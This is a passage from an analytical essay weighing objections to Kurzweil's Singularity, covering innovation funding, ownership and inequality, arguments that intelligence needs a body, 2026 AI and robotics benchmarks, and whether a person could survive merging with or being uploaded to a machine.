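Michele Boldrin and David Levine argue that inventors usually don't need a monopoly. At first only one copy of an invention exists, and everyone who wants to sell copies has to start from it, so the inventor can charge the first buyers for what they expect to earn by reselling. Faster copying may even help, because if demand is elastic, lower prices raise total revenue and make the original worth more. *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008) gives the example of the 9/11 Commission's report, which had no copyright but which W. W. Norton still profited from by publishing the first edition.

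Boldrin and Levine's argument works better for things that take time to copy than for a program that everyone can download as soon as it is released. A customer usually wants only one copy of a program, so demand runs out quickly and the original has little resale value. They accept that some inventions with high development costs would not be profitable under competition, and the large AI systems of 2026 seem likely to be among them.

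Some funding does not depend on selling the invention. The US Defense Department paid for the Arpanet, from which the internet grew. Companies pay programmers to improve the free operating system Linux because they sell something else, such as servers or chips, that works better with it. This corporate funding depends on the other product staying scarce. If nanotechnology made chips nearly free, their makers would have less reason to fund free software. Governments could still tax whatever remained scarce, and in Song's model land rents would be an excellent tax base whenever automation raised them.

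Public funding resolves the objection but weakens Kurzweil's own argument. If the next stage of progress depends on a government budget, a legislature can stop it with an ordinary vote, without changing capitalism.

Research may also become so cheap that it hardly needs funding. If machines do the work of scientists, the wages disappear from D, leaving mostly the cost of chips and electricity. Those are rival goods, so their owners can charge for them even under perfect competition. How much they can charge depends on the technology, and Song compares two cases in a simulation. If computing is one ingredient in production and people want a fixed amount of the product, better technology lets the same chips produce more, and the income from owning them falls from 64 units to almost nothing. If computing sets a hard limit on how much anyone can produce, and people still want more, the income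 rises from 446 units to 607. In that case, chip owners earn money as long as computing is scarce, and investors have a reason to build more of it.

Growth could then finance itself for some time. If these replies are right, the funding objection need not mean that acceleration must stop. It still shows that perfect competition would never have funded that acceleration, so Kurzweil needs firms to keep some temporary advantage, or someone other than customers to pay.

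### Who would own the abundance

Kurzweil usually replies to worries about inequality by saying that the prices of new technologies soon fall to almost nothing. Honigmann (2024), in *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, a review in *The Spectator*, found this the least convincing part of the 2024 book. Kurzweil thinks it a misunderstanding that "wealthy elites would simply hoard this new abundance", and Honigmann asks whether Kurzweil has ever met any of the wealthy elite. More seriously, he argues that each technology in the book will at first create losers faster than it improves society as a whole, while political systems show no sign of getting exponentially better at dealing with this. In his introduction, Kurzweil also expects many workers to suffer economic disruption before the 2030s.

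Falling prices help people only if they have some income, and full automation could take away their wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) expect capital's share of income to rise from its historical range of 20–40% towards 100%, as it does in Nordhaus's model when σ is above one. Incomes would then be at least as unequal as ownership. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything.

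| What the Gini coefficient measures | Value |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Highest national income figure on record (South Africa, 2014) | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public shares | over 0.9 |

If all kinds of wealth became equally productive, the American figure for income would rise to about 0.75. Trammell and Patel expect worse, because poorer families hold most of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. They think a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to prevent extreme inequality. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) treats this claim as separate from the one about labour's share, and notes that the debate also depends on how fast equipment wears out and who actually pays a tax.

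Concentrated ownership would be a serious objection to Kurzweil's promise that life will become profoundly better, but it would not necessarily slow technological progress. The rich save a larger share of their income than the poor, so capital would probably accumulate faster in their hands. Losing ordinary customers would not necessarily stop progress either, because owners in a fully automated economy could buy more machines with the money they once spent on wages.

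The process is more likely to slow if a single firm comes to control the market, for a reason Arrow gave in a 1962 paper. Suppose a monopolist earns $50 million a year from its present system and could earn $60 million from a better one. It would gain only $10 million a year by inventing the better system, while a newcomer that took over the whole market would gain the full $60 million. If development costs the equivalent of $30 million a year, only the newcomer has reason to develop it. In Kurzweil's speech recognition story, three surviving competitors each feared falling behind the others. If the same investors owned all three, they could have much the same reason as a monopolist to delay.

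Ownership also affects whether the result would be a Singularity in Kurzweil's sense, which requires people to merge with machines. If only a few thousand owners could afford the connection, most people's minds might stay as they are even with machine intelligence everywhere. Kurzweil would reply that everyone else will get the same technology a little later for much less money, as happened with his software. But if computing power doubles every sixteen months for the same price, someone 32 months behind has a quarter of the computing power of someone with the latest version. Both might be far more intelligent than anyone alive today, but the person with the latest version would have a large advantage in competing for a job or a house above the bay.

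## Whether intelligence needs a human body

Most of the economic objections assume that machines can become as intelligent as people. Critics who hold the embodiment thesis disagree, because they think human-like intelligence depends on having a living body that acts in a world. For example, a child learns what "heavy" means by trying to lift things, an experience that a computer in a data centre lacks.

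Three different claims go by this name:

- Only a living body can have a mind (the life claim).
- A mind can acquire human-like intelligence only by acting through a body (the learning claim).
- Machines without bodies cannot do enough of the world's work to transform it (the work claim).

If true, the life claim would seriously undermine Kurzweil's Singularity, because neither the part of a merged person that ran on remote computers nor a full copy of a person would have a mind. Machines without minds might still produce an intelligence explosion. The learning claim would only cause delay, since engineers could build or simulate a body for the machine. If the work claim is true, machines may become far more intelligent than people, but the world will change only as fast as someone or something with hands can act on the machines' ideas.

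### Bodily skill and the failure of rules

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty thought that people deal with the world mainly through bodily skills, and that explicit reasoning depends on these skills. He described them in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). A practised typist, he observed, can find every letter without being able to say where it is on the keyboard. The knowledge is in the hands and appears only in typing. Similarly, a visitor to a gallery steps back from a large painting until it looks right, without working out a distance.

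From 1965 the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus turned this idea into a case against AI. Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus*, dates AI's birth as a science of its own to a conference at Dartmouth College only nine years earlier. In an essay on the field's history, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart describe two rival schools, one built on logic and the other on statistics. The logic school held that a computer's symbols could stand for features of the real world as well as for numbers, and that programs could supply the rules connecting them.

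Hubert Dreyfus's argument against the logic school goes roughly like this:

1. A rule-based program has only the facts and rules that programmers gave it, and whatever follows from them.
2. In any real situation nearly all facts are irrelevant, so the program has to pick out the few that matter.
3. A rule for picking them needs another rule to say when it applies, and that rule needs another.
4. People avoid this regress because a skilled body responds to the situation as a whole, without consulting rules.
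5. So no program made of rules can match human intelligence.

A waiter who sees a child running towards him lifts his tray without first having to work out that the colour of the child's shoes is irrelevant.

Dreyfus was largely right about rules. From 1984, Douglas Lenat and his team spent decades writing common-sense knowledge into a system called Cyc, and it never came close to general intelligence. The successful systems came from the statistical school and learn from examples what is relevant, so nobody has to write the rule in step 3. But this success also counts against Dreyfus, because he and his brother expected even a neural network to generalise as people do only if it shared their bodies, needs and culture.

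Some of Dreyfus's other claims were too confident. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked his claim that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of its 29 matches against human players, beating all the beginners and losing to all the advanced players. This took 56 years, so the problem was a hard one.

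Dreyfus's most durable criticism is of the "first step fallacy", a mistake he learned of from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It consists of treating an early, limited success as proof that the same path leads to the goal. *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* illustrates it with a monkey that climbs a tree and gets a little nearer the moon. This is a good reply to Kurzweil's list of sceptics' failed predictions, which could keep growing without machines ever reaching human intelligence. But pointing out the fallacy only rebuts a bad argument that AI will succeed. To argue that it will fail, Dreyfus had to show where progress would stop, and for that he relied on the claim that intelligence needs a body.

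### Whether a mind has to be alive

Enactive theories of mind offer the best-developed version of the life claim. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch introduced the approach in *The Embodied Mind* (1991), and Thompson later tied it closely to biology. A bacterium swims towards sugar, which is food only because the bacterium needs it to stay alive. On this view, the bacterium's surroundings therefore already have a primitive sort of meaning for it. A thermostat responds to its surroundings too, but has nothing to lose if the room gets cold. Enactivists see a similar difference between people and computers, because even a program that correctly diagnoses a fatal illness has no life of its own to fear for.

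This seems a plausible account of why anything matters to a living creature. It is an objection to machine intelligence only if nothing can perform well unless things matter to it. Chess programs are a counterexample to that as a general rule. A defender could limit the claim to open-ended work, where nobody has told the machine what counts as success, and the evidence there is less clear. The theory also allows for artificial life, so a machine that had to keep itself going might meet its conditions.

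The biochemist Michael Denton made a different objection, which Kurzweil calls the criticism from holism. It concerns how organisms are organised and does not depend on what they are made of, though Alan paraphrases it as "AI isn't biological". A watchmaker makes each wheel separately, and the wheel keeps its shape in the watch, whereas the parts of an organism form one another. A protein takes its shape from the interactions of all its parts at once, and an egg grows into an animal that makes more eggs. Denton argued that abilities such as intelligence emerge from this kind of organisation and that machines lack it.

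The New Atlantis complained that Kurzweil's 2009 talk answered common misconceptions and avoided his smartest critics. That criticism is less fair to his 2005 book, where he answered Denton in some detail. He accepted much of Denton's description of organisms but denied that engineers must build everything like a watch. His own work on pattern recognition used self-organising methods, in which the solution is spread across the whole system.

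Neural networks have since strengthened Kurzweil's reply. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and any one of them means almost nothing outside the network. Denton is still right about the hardware, since chips do not grow or heal. His objection therefore holds only if intelligence requires hardware that forms itself, and he gave no good reason to think so.

The science fiction writer Charles Stross combined biology with economics in a 2011 essay, which CodeProject's *Three arguments against the singularity* reproduces. He admitted that he could not prove a singularity impossible but thought it unlikely, for these reasons:

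1. Human intelligence emerges from human physiology, and evolution kept it because it helped primates survive.
2. What helps a primate survive is of little use to a machine, or to people who want useful work from one.
3. So there will be little demand for a machine with human-equivalent intelligence.
4. The road to superintelligence passes through human-equivalent intelligence, so superintelligence is unlikely too.

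Stross argued that nobody wants a robot housekeeper that watches sport all day or a computer that has to sleep 30% of the time. He expected machines to have "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain".

The problem is in the third step, where "human-equivalent" can mean either resembling a person or being able to do what a person can do. Stross gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will pay for a machine that resembles a person, but customers would pay a great deal for one with a person's abilities, and the fourth step requires only those abilities. The economist Robin Hanson replied similarly in *Stross on Singularity*, on Overcoming Bias. He agreed that people would design AI systems without human failings, but pointed out that we can infer little from this about when such systems will arrive or how fast they will improve. A reader of Stross's essay added that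 demand need not be large, saying he could name half a dozen people, himself included, who would build a machine with a will of its own tomorrow if they could.

The claim that intelligence requires life therefore fails as an objection to an intelligence explosion. Lifeless machines may lack something important, but nobody has shown that they need it to do science or engineering. The objection may still apply to Kurzweil's Singularity, where it matters whether the machine part of a person is really part of a mind. That depends partly on whether machines can be conscious.

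### Copying a brain without its body

Arnold Kling, the economist who tested Kurzweil's growth forecast, raised a more practical difficulty on Econlib (2008). Hanson expected the Singularity to come through brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a human brain. Kling asked whether such an emulator, put in place of his brain, could direct his body to catch a baseball. He did not see how it could, because it had not lived in his body while he was learning to catch.

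A commenter replied that the pattern in the emulator had lived in Kling's body. If the copy includes the changes that practice made in his brain, it also includes the skill. This reply works against the objection as Kling stated it. His argument does apply to an artificial brain that engineers design from scratch, but another commenter said that a brain that could learn to operate Kling's body in a year or two would be impressive enough.

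The reply assumes that the skill is all in the brain, but some of it depends on the spinal cord, the stretch of the tendons and the length of the arms. A copy in a different body would therefore have to adjust, as people do when their own bodies change. A teenager who grows ten centimetres doesn't have to learn to catch from the beginning. Kling's objection therefore raises the question of how much of the body engineers must copy or imitate along with the brain.

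Kurzweil had used almost the same example in 2005. He wrote that a child catches a fly ball by moving so that the ball keeps a steady course across the field of view, a simple trick that avoids solving equations for the ball's flight. He thought that the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, learns such tricks, and he took an early computer simulation of part of it as evidence that engineers could reproduce them.

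Kurzweil agreed that a copied mind would need a body, because so much human thinking concerns physical needs and desires. He thought the body could be a virtual one in a simulated world or a physical one made by nanotechnology. Stross also accepted the need for a body, but suspected that simulating it and its surroundings would be the hardest part. He quoted the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared a human mind in a world of software to someone in a deep-sea diving suit plodding among dolphins. A simulated body might keep the copy sane but make it slow and expensive to run, which would count against Kurzweil's thesis even if the copying works.

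Both replies assume that scientists can understand or copy the brain. In 2010 the biologist PZ Myers attacked Kurzweil for supposedly planning to work out the brain's design from the genome. Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Responds To PZ Myers* quotes Kurzweil's answer that the genome was not part of his strategy. He was relying on studies of single neurons, scans of the connections between them, and research on what clusters of neurons do.

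Those methods have made progress, though much more slowly than Kurzweil expected. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion. Biologists have had a diagram of a small worm's 302 neurons since 1986 and still cannot fully predict the worm's behaviour from it. In 2006 Kurzweil gave twenty years for working out the principles of the brain's regions. That time has passed, and most of those principles remain unknown. The slow progress is a setback for copying people, but it has mattered less for machine intelligence, because today's AI systems owe very little to brain scans.

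### What machines have learned without bodies

The record in 2026 of systems that learned mainly from text and images is very different from what we would expect if human-like intelligence had to come through a body. If it did, these systems should recall facts well but do badly at anything that requires real understanding.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). When that tier appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, on an earlier version of the set. By Anthropic's own count, its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company adopted in May (*When AI builds itself*, June 2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that the success rate of AI agents on OSWorld, a test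 of everyday computer tasks, rose from roughly 12% to 66.3%, within 6 percentage points of human performance.

Mathematics and software could be special cases, since both consist of symbols. ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of the learning claim. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what the goal is. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best AI system scored 0.5% in March 2026 and that Astra scored 62.7% in September under the same standard conditions. With extra memory-management features that OpenAI designed, Astra scored 99.9%.

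A defender of the learning claim has two reasonable answers. The first is that people with bodies wrote the text, so the machines rely on what those people learned. That is true, but it means a machine can acquire such knowledge without living through the experience. The second is that companies also train these systems by letting them act, for instance by running programs and observing the results. If a keyboard and a screen count as a body, the learning claim may be correct, but then every AI agent already has a body and the claim does not rule out machine intelligence.

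### LeCun's argument from the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy. These models learn by predicting the next piece of text, but texts leave out most of what people know about physical things because writers assume readers already know it. LeCun argues that a system without this knowledge cannot predict what its actions will do, and so cannot plan them properly. He wants machines to build a model of the world from video and other sensory data instead.

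In his talks he supports this with a rough calculation. A large language model reads about 30 trillion tokens, at some 3 bytes each, while a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes:

text: 3 × 10¹³ tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

child: 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 × 10⁶ bytes ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

So a small child has already taken in as much data as the model, from a source the model has never used. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because most of what reaches the eye in one second repeats what reached it the second before. Children born blind also grow up to be as intelligent as anyone else, although they receive none of this data and rely on their other senses.

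LeCun has also been wrong about what text leaves out. In a 2022 interview, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a far more advanced language model would never learn this. Language models were soon answering such questions correctly. He could fairly reply that answering questions about a table is easier than using a table.

The BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual contest for simulated robots, tests whether intelligence needs a human body. Its 100 household tasks range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, and a robot's score on a task is the share of the goal conditions it meets. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes the entry that finished ninth in 2026. The team trained a robot-control model on about 1,950 hours of demonstrations by human operators. On 14 tasks where this model was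 weak, they let Astra direct the robot. The control model averaged 0.108 on these tasks and Astra 0.639.

The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's ability, because the team chose some of the tasks after seeing it do better on them. Astra also had the advantage of practising each task beforehand, studying the human demonstrations, and being able to repeat failed steps. During the contest it chose goals, such as where to put the gripper, and an ordinary program worked out the joint movements. The simulation paused while Astra thought, so a typical episode took about 17 times longer than real time. Each typical episode also cost tens of dollars.

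Even so, Astra was not retrained for this work, and the robot had no sense of touch. In the last two days of practice, it succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts in rooms with an unfamiliar layout. A system with no idea of how objects behave could hardly have done that. But it lacked the kind of skill Merleau-Ponty saw in typists, who have the keyboard "in their hands", because the world had to stop before each of its actions.

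LeCun's view of the value of video has stronger support. *ZimaBlue* (2026) trained a robot model on large amounts of video before teaching it to act, then tested it in simulated kitchens on long tasks that were new to it. Its success rate rose with the amount of video and reached 16.5%, compared with 7.9% for a rival system. Machines evidently learn something useful about movement from video, though this model still failed in about five out of six attempts.

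The learning claim is therefore false for a large part of human intelligence, including mathematics, programming and solving unfamiliar puzzles. It may well be true of physical skill, which still seems to take practice. But Astra practised in a simulated body, much as Kurzweil said machines could, so this version of the claim doesn't rule out a singularity.

### What robots can do in 2026

In the 1980s Moravec observed that it was easier to make a computer do well on an intelligence test than to give it the physical skills of a one-year-old. He thought this was because evolution had refined animals' sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was a recent addition that only seemed hard because people were not very good at it.

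His observation is still fairly accurate. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) reviews what robots could do without human control in February 2026. The table gives some of its findings.

| Task | Setting | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking varied goods and unloading boxes | Working warehouses | Over 99%, according to roboticists | About human speed or faster |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | One-hour demonstration | About 95% | Four times slower than a person |
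| Folding napkins | 24-hour run without human help | 99.4% | About 60% of human speed |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | Demonstrations | 95% | Several times slower |
| Folding jeans | Demonstrations | 75% | At least ten times slower |
| Cooking a pasta dish or making a salad | None | No general-purpose robot had tried | Unknown |

Robots do best at simple work in buildings their owners can arrange around them. They have also done well at navigation, and Stanford HAI reports that self-driving vehicles have reached mass-scale deployment. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot can be ten centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it picks up a glass.

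In an unfamiliar home, a robot has to handle both a new room and new objects. The company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model on data from around 104 homes. In new homes, it tidied bedrooms and made beds almost as well as a model trained in those homes, although it often failed at the first attempt. A later model folded 50 new items of clothing in a house it had not seen. But Rivière and Denain found no tests of harder changes, such as a nearly full dishwasher or food dried onto a plate. They warn readers not to assume that a robot can repeat a task in a new setting unless someone has shown it doing so. This is a practical version of Dreyfus's warning about first steps.

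Stanford HAI's report puts robots' success rate at 12% of "real household tasks". This widely repeated figure needs correcting, because the tasks are realistic but the homes are simulated. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces it to BEHAVIOR-1K, the collection of tasks behind the BEHAVIOR Challenge, where the top team completed 12.4%. Larchenko and colleagues report that their entry completed 27.3% in the 2026 contest, which had twice as many tasks as in 2025 and gave robots less time for each. The organisers did not check this result, since they re-ran only the top entries.

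Larger collections of data are helping too. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model trained on over 100,000 hours of real robot movements. It averaged 57.4% on the same simulated kitchen test used for ZimaBlue, nearly 11 percentage points above the previous best. That average includes many single actions and familiar combinations of them, so it is not comparable with ZimaBlue's 16.5% on unfamiliar combinations.

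Stross once told an interviewer that he would start stocking up on canned food and ammunition if someone showed him a household robot that could clean a toilet or put a new hem on a pair of jeans. A robot that can fold jeans three times out of four is still some way short of passing that test.

The claim about work is correct as of 2026. Machines without bodies cannot cook, nurse or build houses, and the robots that might do these jobs are too slow and unreliable outside controlled settings. Software can tell people how to do the work, but the work is then limited by how fast people can do it. How much this holds back the whole economy depends on how much the slowest tasks limit the rest of production.

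The evidence does not show that this limit is permanent, and an intelligence explosion may not need robots that can work in an unfamiliar kitchen. It does need chips, power stations and data centres. Chips are made in factories, the kind of controlled setting where robots already work best. Data centres and power stations are harder for robots to build because construction sites change every day, and Rivière and Denain find autonomy much more difficult there than in warehouses. For the next few years, a machine intelligence would still depend on human construction workers to expand its computing power.

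## Whether a person can merge with a machine

Kurzweil's Singularity requires people to merge with machines, so an AI system that could do everything a person can do, and also build its own power stations, would not be enough to bring it about.

A merger could take two forms. In an extension, a living brain stays in place and gains artificial neurons elsewhere. In a replacement, machinery takes over from the brain until nothing biological is left. The 2024 definition requires only an extension, but Kurzweil also promises that people will outlive their bodies, which would require a replacement. Most of the philosophical objections are about replacement.

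### The pattern view and the copy

*Celebrating* (Kurzweil, 2020), which marks the fifteenth anniversary of his 2005 book, reissues his essay "Who Am I? What Am I?" Kurzweil first argues that he is not the matter in his body and brain, because the body replaces its matter within weeks, even the molecules inside neurons. The arrangement lasts, like the shape that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. On this pattern view, a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever the pattern continues.

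Kurzweil is partly wrong that the brain's matter is replaced. Neurons replace most of their molecules, but measurements of carbon-14 from nuclear weapons tests show that the DNA in a neuron of the cortex is about as old as the person. The pattern view doesn't need his claim, though, because it would be strange if anyone's identity depended on those few atoms.

Kurzweil applies the pattern view to his own father, who died in 1970 and whom he plans to re-create. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical book chapter about Kurzweil, quotes him as saying that "a person is a mind file" and describes the plan. An AI system would work from 50 boxes of letters, music and papers, DNA from the grave, and the memories of people who knew his father. Kurzweil accepts that some will deny that the result is his father, but argues that it would be more like his father than his father would have been had he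 lived. This argument is about resemblance and doesn't establish that the result would be the same person. Most of what his father remembered is not in the letters or the DNA, so even if a person is a pattern, his father's pattern ended in 1970.

A perfect copy raises a harder problem. In the essay, Kurzweil imagines that someone scans him in his sleep and builds a copy with all his memories. In the morning he is told that he now exists in a more durable form and that nobody needs his old body any more. He writes that he "may beg to differ". The copy is not him, because he is still there, and the two lives diverge from the moment the copy wakes.

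This case refutes the simplest pattern view. If having the pattern were enough to be Kurzweil, he and the copy would both be Kurzweil, and two people would be one person. The philosopher John Searle raised the same difficulty in a 1999 review for The New York Review of Books. He imagined someone making a million copies of himself, and asked which of them would get to vote and which would be married to his spouse.

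Derek Parfit offered a way to keep most of the pattern view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He argued that people should care less about identity than about the continuity of their memories and character, which, unlike identity, can branch. On Parfit's view, dying while a copy lives on is about as good as ordinary survival. But Kurzweil's reaction to losing his old body suggests that he doesn't believe this.

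### Gradual replacement

Kurzweil then compares the copy with a brain that surgeons replace a little at a time. He reasons that if copying him and destroying the original would be the end of him, gradual replacement would be too, because both leave a new version and no old one. But his body already replaces itself, so he wonders whether someone who merely resembles him is constantly taking his place. He leaves the question open.

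The dilemma comes from looking only at the end result. If a shipyard renews every plank of a ship over twenty years, the owner still has the same ship. If the yard builds an exact replica and burns the original, the owner has a different ship, even if nobody can tell the two results apart. Kurzweil's 2024 book answers the dilemma in roughly this way, according to *Immortality through AI?* (Faruque 2026), a chapter on Kurzweil and Islamic philosophy. Kurzweil treats the digital copy, "You 2", as someone else, but holds that a person whose brain changes gradually remains the same person because nothing interrupts the brain's information and function.

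If identity depends on continuity as well as pattern, Kurzweil has to say how gradual the change must be. Replacing 1% of a brain every day for a hundred days looks like renewal, while replacing all of it in a tenth of a second looks like copying the brain and destroying the original. There is no obvious rate in between at which the person would stop surviving the change.

Set out in steps, his argument is:

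1. If an artificial part does the same job as a small part of the brain, a person survives the exchange with consciousness intact.
2. A person who survives each exchange in a series survives the whole series.
3. Engineers can make artificial parts that do the job of every part of the brain.
4. So a person can survive with an entirely artificial brain.

Kurzweil supports the first premise by citing cochlear implants and implants for Parkinson's disease. A cochlear implant stimulates the auditory nerve, so it replaces no part of the brain. He writes that the Parkinson's implant replaces the cortical neurons that the disease destroys. But the disease does its best-known damage to cells deep in the midbrain, and the implant only sends electrical pulses into the circuits that remain. People survive losing parts of the brain to strokes and surgery, so replacing a small part need not be fatal, but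 it is much harder to establish whether consciousness would stay intact.

The philosopher David Chalmers argued in 1995 that a person's experience would survive the gradual replacement of her neurons with artificial ones. If artificial neurons could not support experience, hers would fade during the operation, but her behaviour would stay the same because each new part would do the old one's job. Halfway through, she would sincerely describe a brilliant red sunset while seeing hardly any colour. Chalmers rejected this outcome because he thought it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about her own mind. Searle had imagined the same operation in 1992 and found a worse outcome conceivable, in which the patient goes blind while hearing his own mouth report that he can see. Neither story contradicts itself, so we cannot learn which would happen by imagining the operation.

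The second premise resembles an old puzzle about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but someone who keeps taking grains eventually has no heap. Kurzweil reasons similarly when he asks whether a person with ten nanobots (robots the size of a blood cell) in the brain is still human, and then asks about 500 million. If each of a thousand exchanges removed a thousandth of a person's consciousness, nobody would notice any single loss, but nothing would remain at the end. The second premise can therefore be relied on only if each exchange causes no loss at all.

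Engineering work on the third premise has barely begun. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil points to implants that partly replace the hippocampus, a region that forms memories. But the devices researchers have tried in people stimulate the patient's own hippocampus to improve memory, rather than replacing part of it.

### What else a person might be

Eric Olson, the best-known defender of animalism, argued in *The Human Animal* (1997) that a person is a living organism. The human animal sitting in your chair has a working brain, so it thinks. If you were something other than that animal, the chair would hold two thinkers, and you could not tell which one you were. The simpler conclusion is that you are the animal. On this view, a scanner that transmitted your brain's pattern would leave you behind, because an animal cannot be sent through a cable.

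The usual objection to animalism is that most people think you would go with your cerebrum, the upper part of the brain, if surgeons moved it into another body. Olson has to say that you would stay behind without a mind. He accepts this and suggests that people may care about psychological continuity even when it does not preserve identity. But that weakens animalism as an objection to Kurzweil, since people who care mainly about such continuity might not mind ceasing to exist as animals.

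Animalism is also compatible with extending a person by machine. A woman with a pacemaker is still the same animal, and so is a woman with a link to the cloud. An animalist might call the remote computers her tools instead of parts of her, but she would survive the connection.

Aristotle and Thomas Aquinas held that a person is a union of matter and soul, where the soul is the form that makes a body a living human being. Because the soul is the form of one particular living body, engineers could not install it somewhere else, though it resembles Kurzweil's pattern. Faruque presents a related view from Islamic philosophy, in which the self, or *nafs*, stands between body and spirit and shares in the qualities of both. The self is conscious by being directly present to itself, before any particular thought and without representing anything. Computers work by processing representations, so a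 copy of all the information in a brain would leave out the self.

Faruque's conclusion follows if consciousness is fundamentally non-physical, as he takes it to be. But Kurzweil denies this, and the chapter gives his supporters little reason to change their minds. Faruque also accepts that silicon devices already restore functions of the nervous system, and he finds it hard to say how much replacement would turn a person into a machine. If a self remains after its body receives an artificial arm, it might also remain after its brain receives an artificial part.

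Kurzweil often writes as though a person were simply a conscious subject, who survives as long as someone is having the experiences. He says that only the entity itself can know whether it is conscious, and that no instrument could detect consciousness without philosophical assumptions built into it. If he is right, nobody could confirm that a person survives having their brain replaced by a computer, because a perfect imitation of Kurzweil would also insist that it was him and felt fine.

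### Searle, Lanier and Seth on consciousness

Searle doubted that the computer would be conscious. In his Chinese Room argument, introduced in 1980, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man produces the right symbols without knowing what they mean, and Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes Searle's aim as showing that digital computers cannot understand language or think. In his review of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he added that simulating a process does not duplicate it, so even a perfect computer simulation of a stomach would not digest a pizza.

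Kurzweil answered in a letter to The New York Review of Books that a properly designed artificial stomach could digest food. He meant to build "functionally equivalent re-creations" of the brain's powers, which he considered more than simulations. He wrote that the man in Searle's Chinese room was only one component and that the whole system understood Chinese, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. Angelica (2001), in *RE*, posted excerpts from a longer reply in which Kurzweil claimed that Searle's reasoning would also prove that human brains understand nothing.

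Searle replied that "functionally equivalent" was ambiguous, since a pocket calculator matches a person in the answers it gives but not in the conscious thinking behind them. He also said that Kurzweil had misrepresented him as believing that only neurons can produce consciousness. Searle saw no objection in principle to conscious hardware with a different chemistry, provided it had the brain's power to cause consciousness.

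The disagreement is over whether consciousness is more like arithmetic or digestion. A computer that simulates a calculator really calculates, but one that simulates a stomach does not digest anything. The Chinese Room does not settle this, because the whole system might understand Chinese even if the man does not. But Kurzweil's stomach example supports Searle, because an artificial stomach needs acid and enzymes whatever program it runs. If the brain is similar, people will need special hardware, and the simulated neurons in the 2024 definition will not be enough.

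In "One Half a Manifesto" (2000), Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, attacked a set of beliefs he called cybernetic totalism, including the beliefs that people are only patterns of information and that subjective experience is unreal or unimportant. In "One Half of an Argument" (2001), Kurzweil agreed that experience is real and called consciousness the most important ontological question. This concession does not help the view that people are patterns of information, because if science cannot measure experience, a scan of everything measurable might miss it.

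They disagreed more sharply about software. Lanier thought that complex programs were so brittle that faster hardware would not turn into better minds. Kurzweil replied that software already landed aircraft reliably. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years, while the price-performance of hardware doubled every year. At those rates, price-performance would improve about 18 trillion times from 2001 to 2045, and productivity about 160 times. He expected to close the gap with self-organising methods such as neural networks, and he has turned out to be largely right about machine intelligence. But a link inside somebody's skull must work safely for decades, and Kurzweil himself wrote that self-organising systems can behave in ways their designers cannot predict.

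The neuroscientist Anil Seth argues in a 2025 paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* that consciousness depends on life. He says a brain does not divide into hardware and software, because what a neuron does depends on what it is made of. He also says the brain constantly predicts its sensory signals, including those from the heart and gut, to keep the body alive. On his account, conscious feeling arises from this regulation, so computation alone is unlikely to produce it.

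Seth's argument challenges the third premise about gradual replacement. Some neurons seem to fire partly to clear away waste from their own metabolism, so a silicon replacement that did exactly the same job would need a metabolism too. Kurzweil could answer that engineers need to copy only the parts of the job that matter for consciousness. This answer is reasonable, but nobody knows which parts those are. Seth does not claim to have proved his view, and he allows that machines more like living things might be conscious.

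If Seth is right, an extended person would have a conscious brain connected to unconscious machinery. The machinery could still be part of the person. Kurzweil notes that the cerebellum, which holds more neurons than the neocortex, guides a dancer's movements without the dancer's awareness, and people still regard it as part of themselves. Remote neurons could likewise make a person more intelligent without being conscious, but they would not provide the expanded consciousness that Kurzweil also promises.

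### Agar's wager

In *Humanity's End* (2010), the philosopher Nicholas Agar uses a version of Pascal's wager to consider whether a person should upload (move their mind to a computer and discard the brain) if nobody can know in advance whether the person would survive. Uploading might give you a better life, or it might kill you and leave a copy that wrongly believes it is you. Agar argues that it is prudent to refuse if you can have a long, healthy life through enhanced biology instead.

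Let p be the probability that you survive, U the value to you of life as an upload, and B the value of staying biological. If death counts as zero, uploading is worth the risk only when

p × U > B

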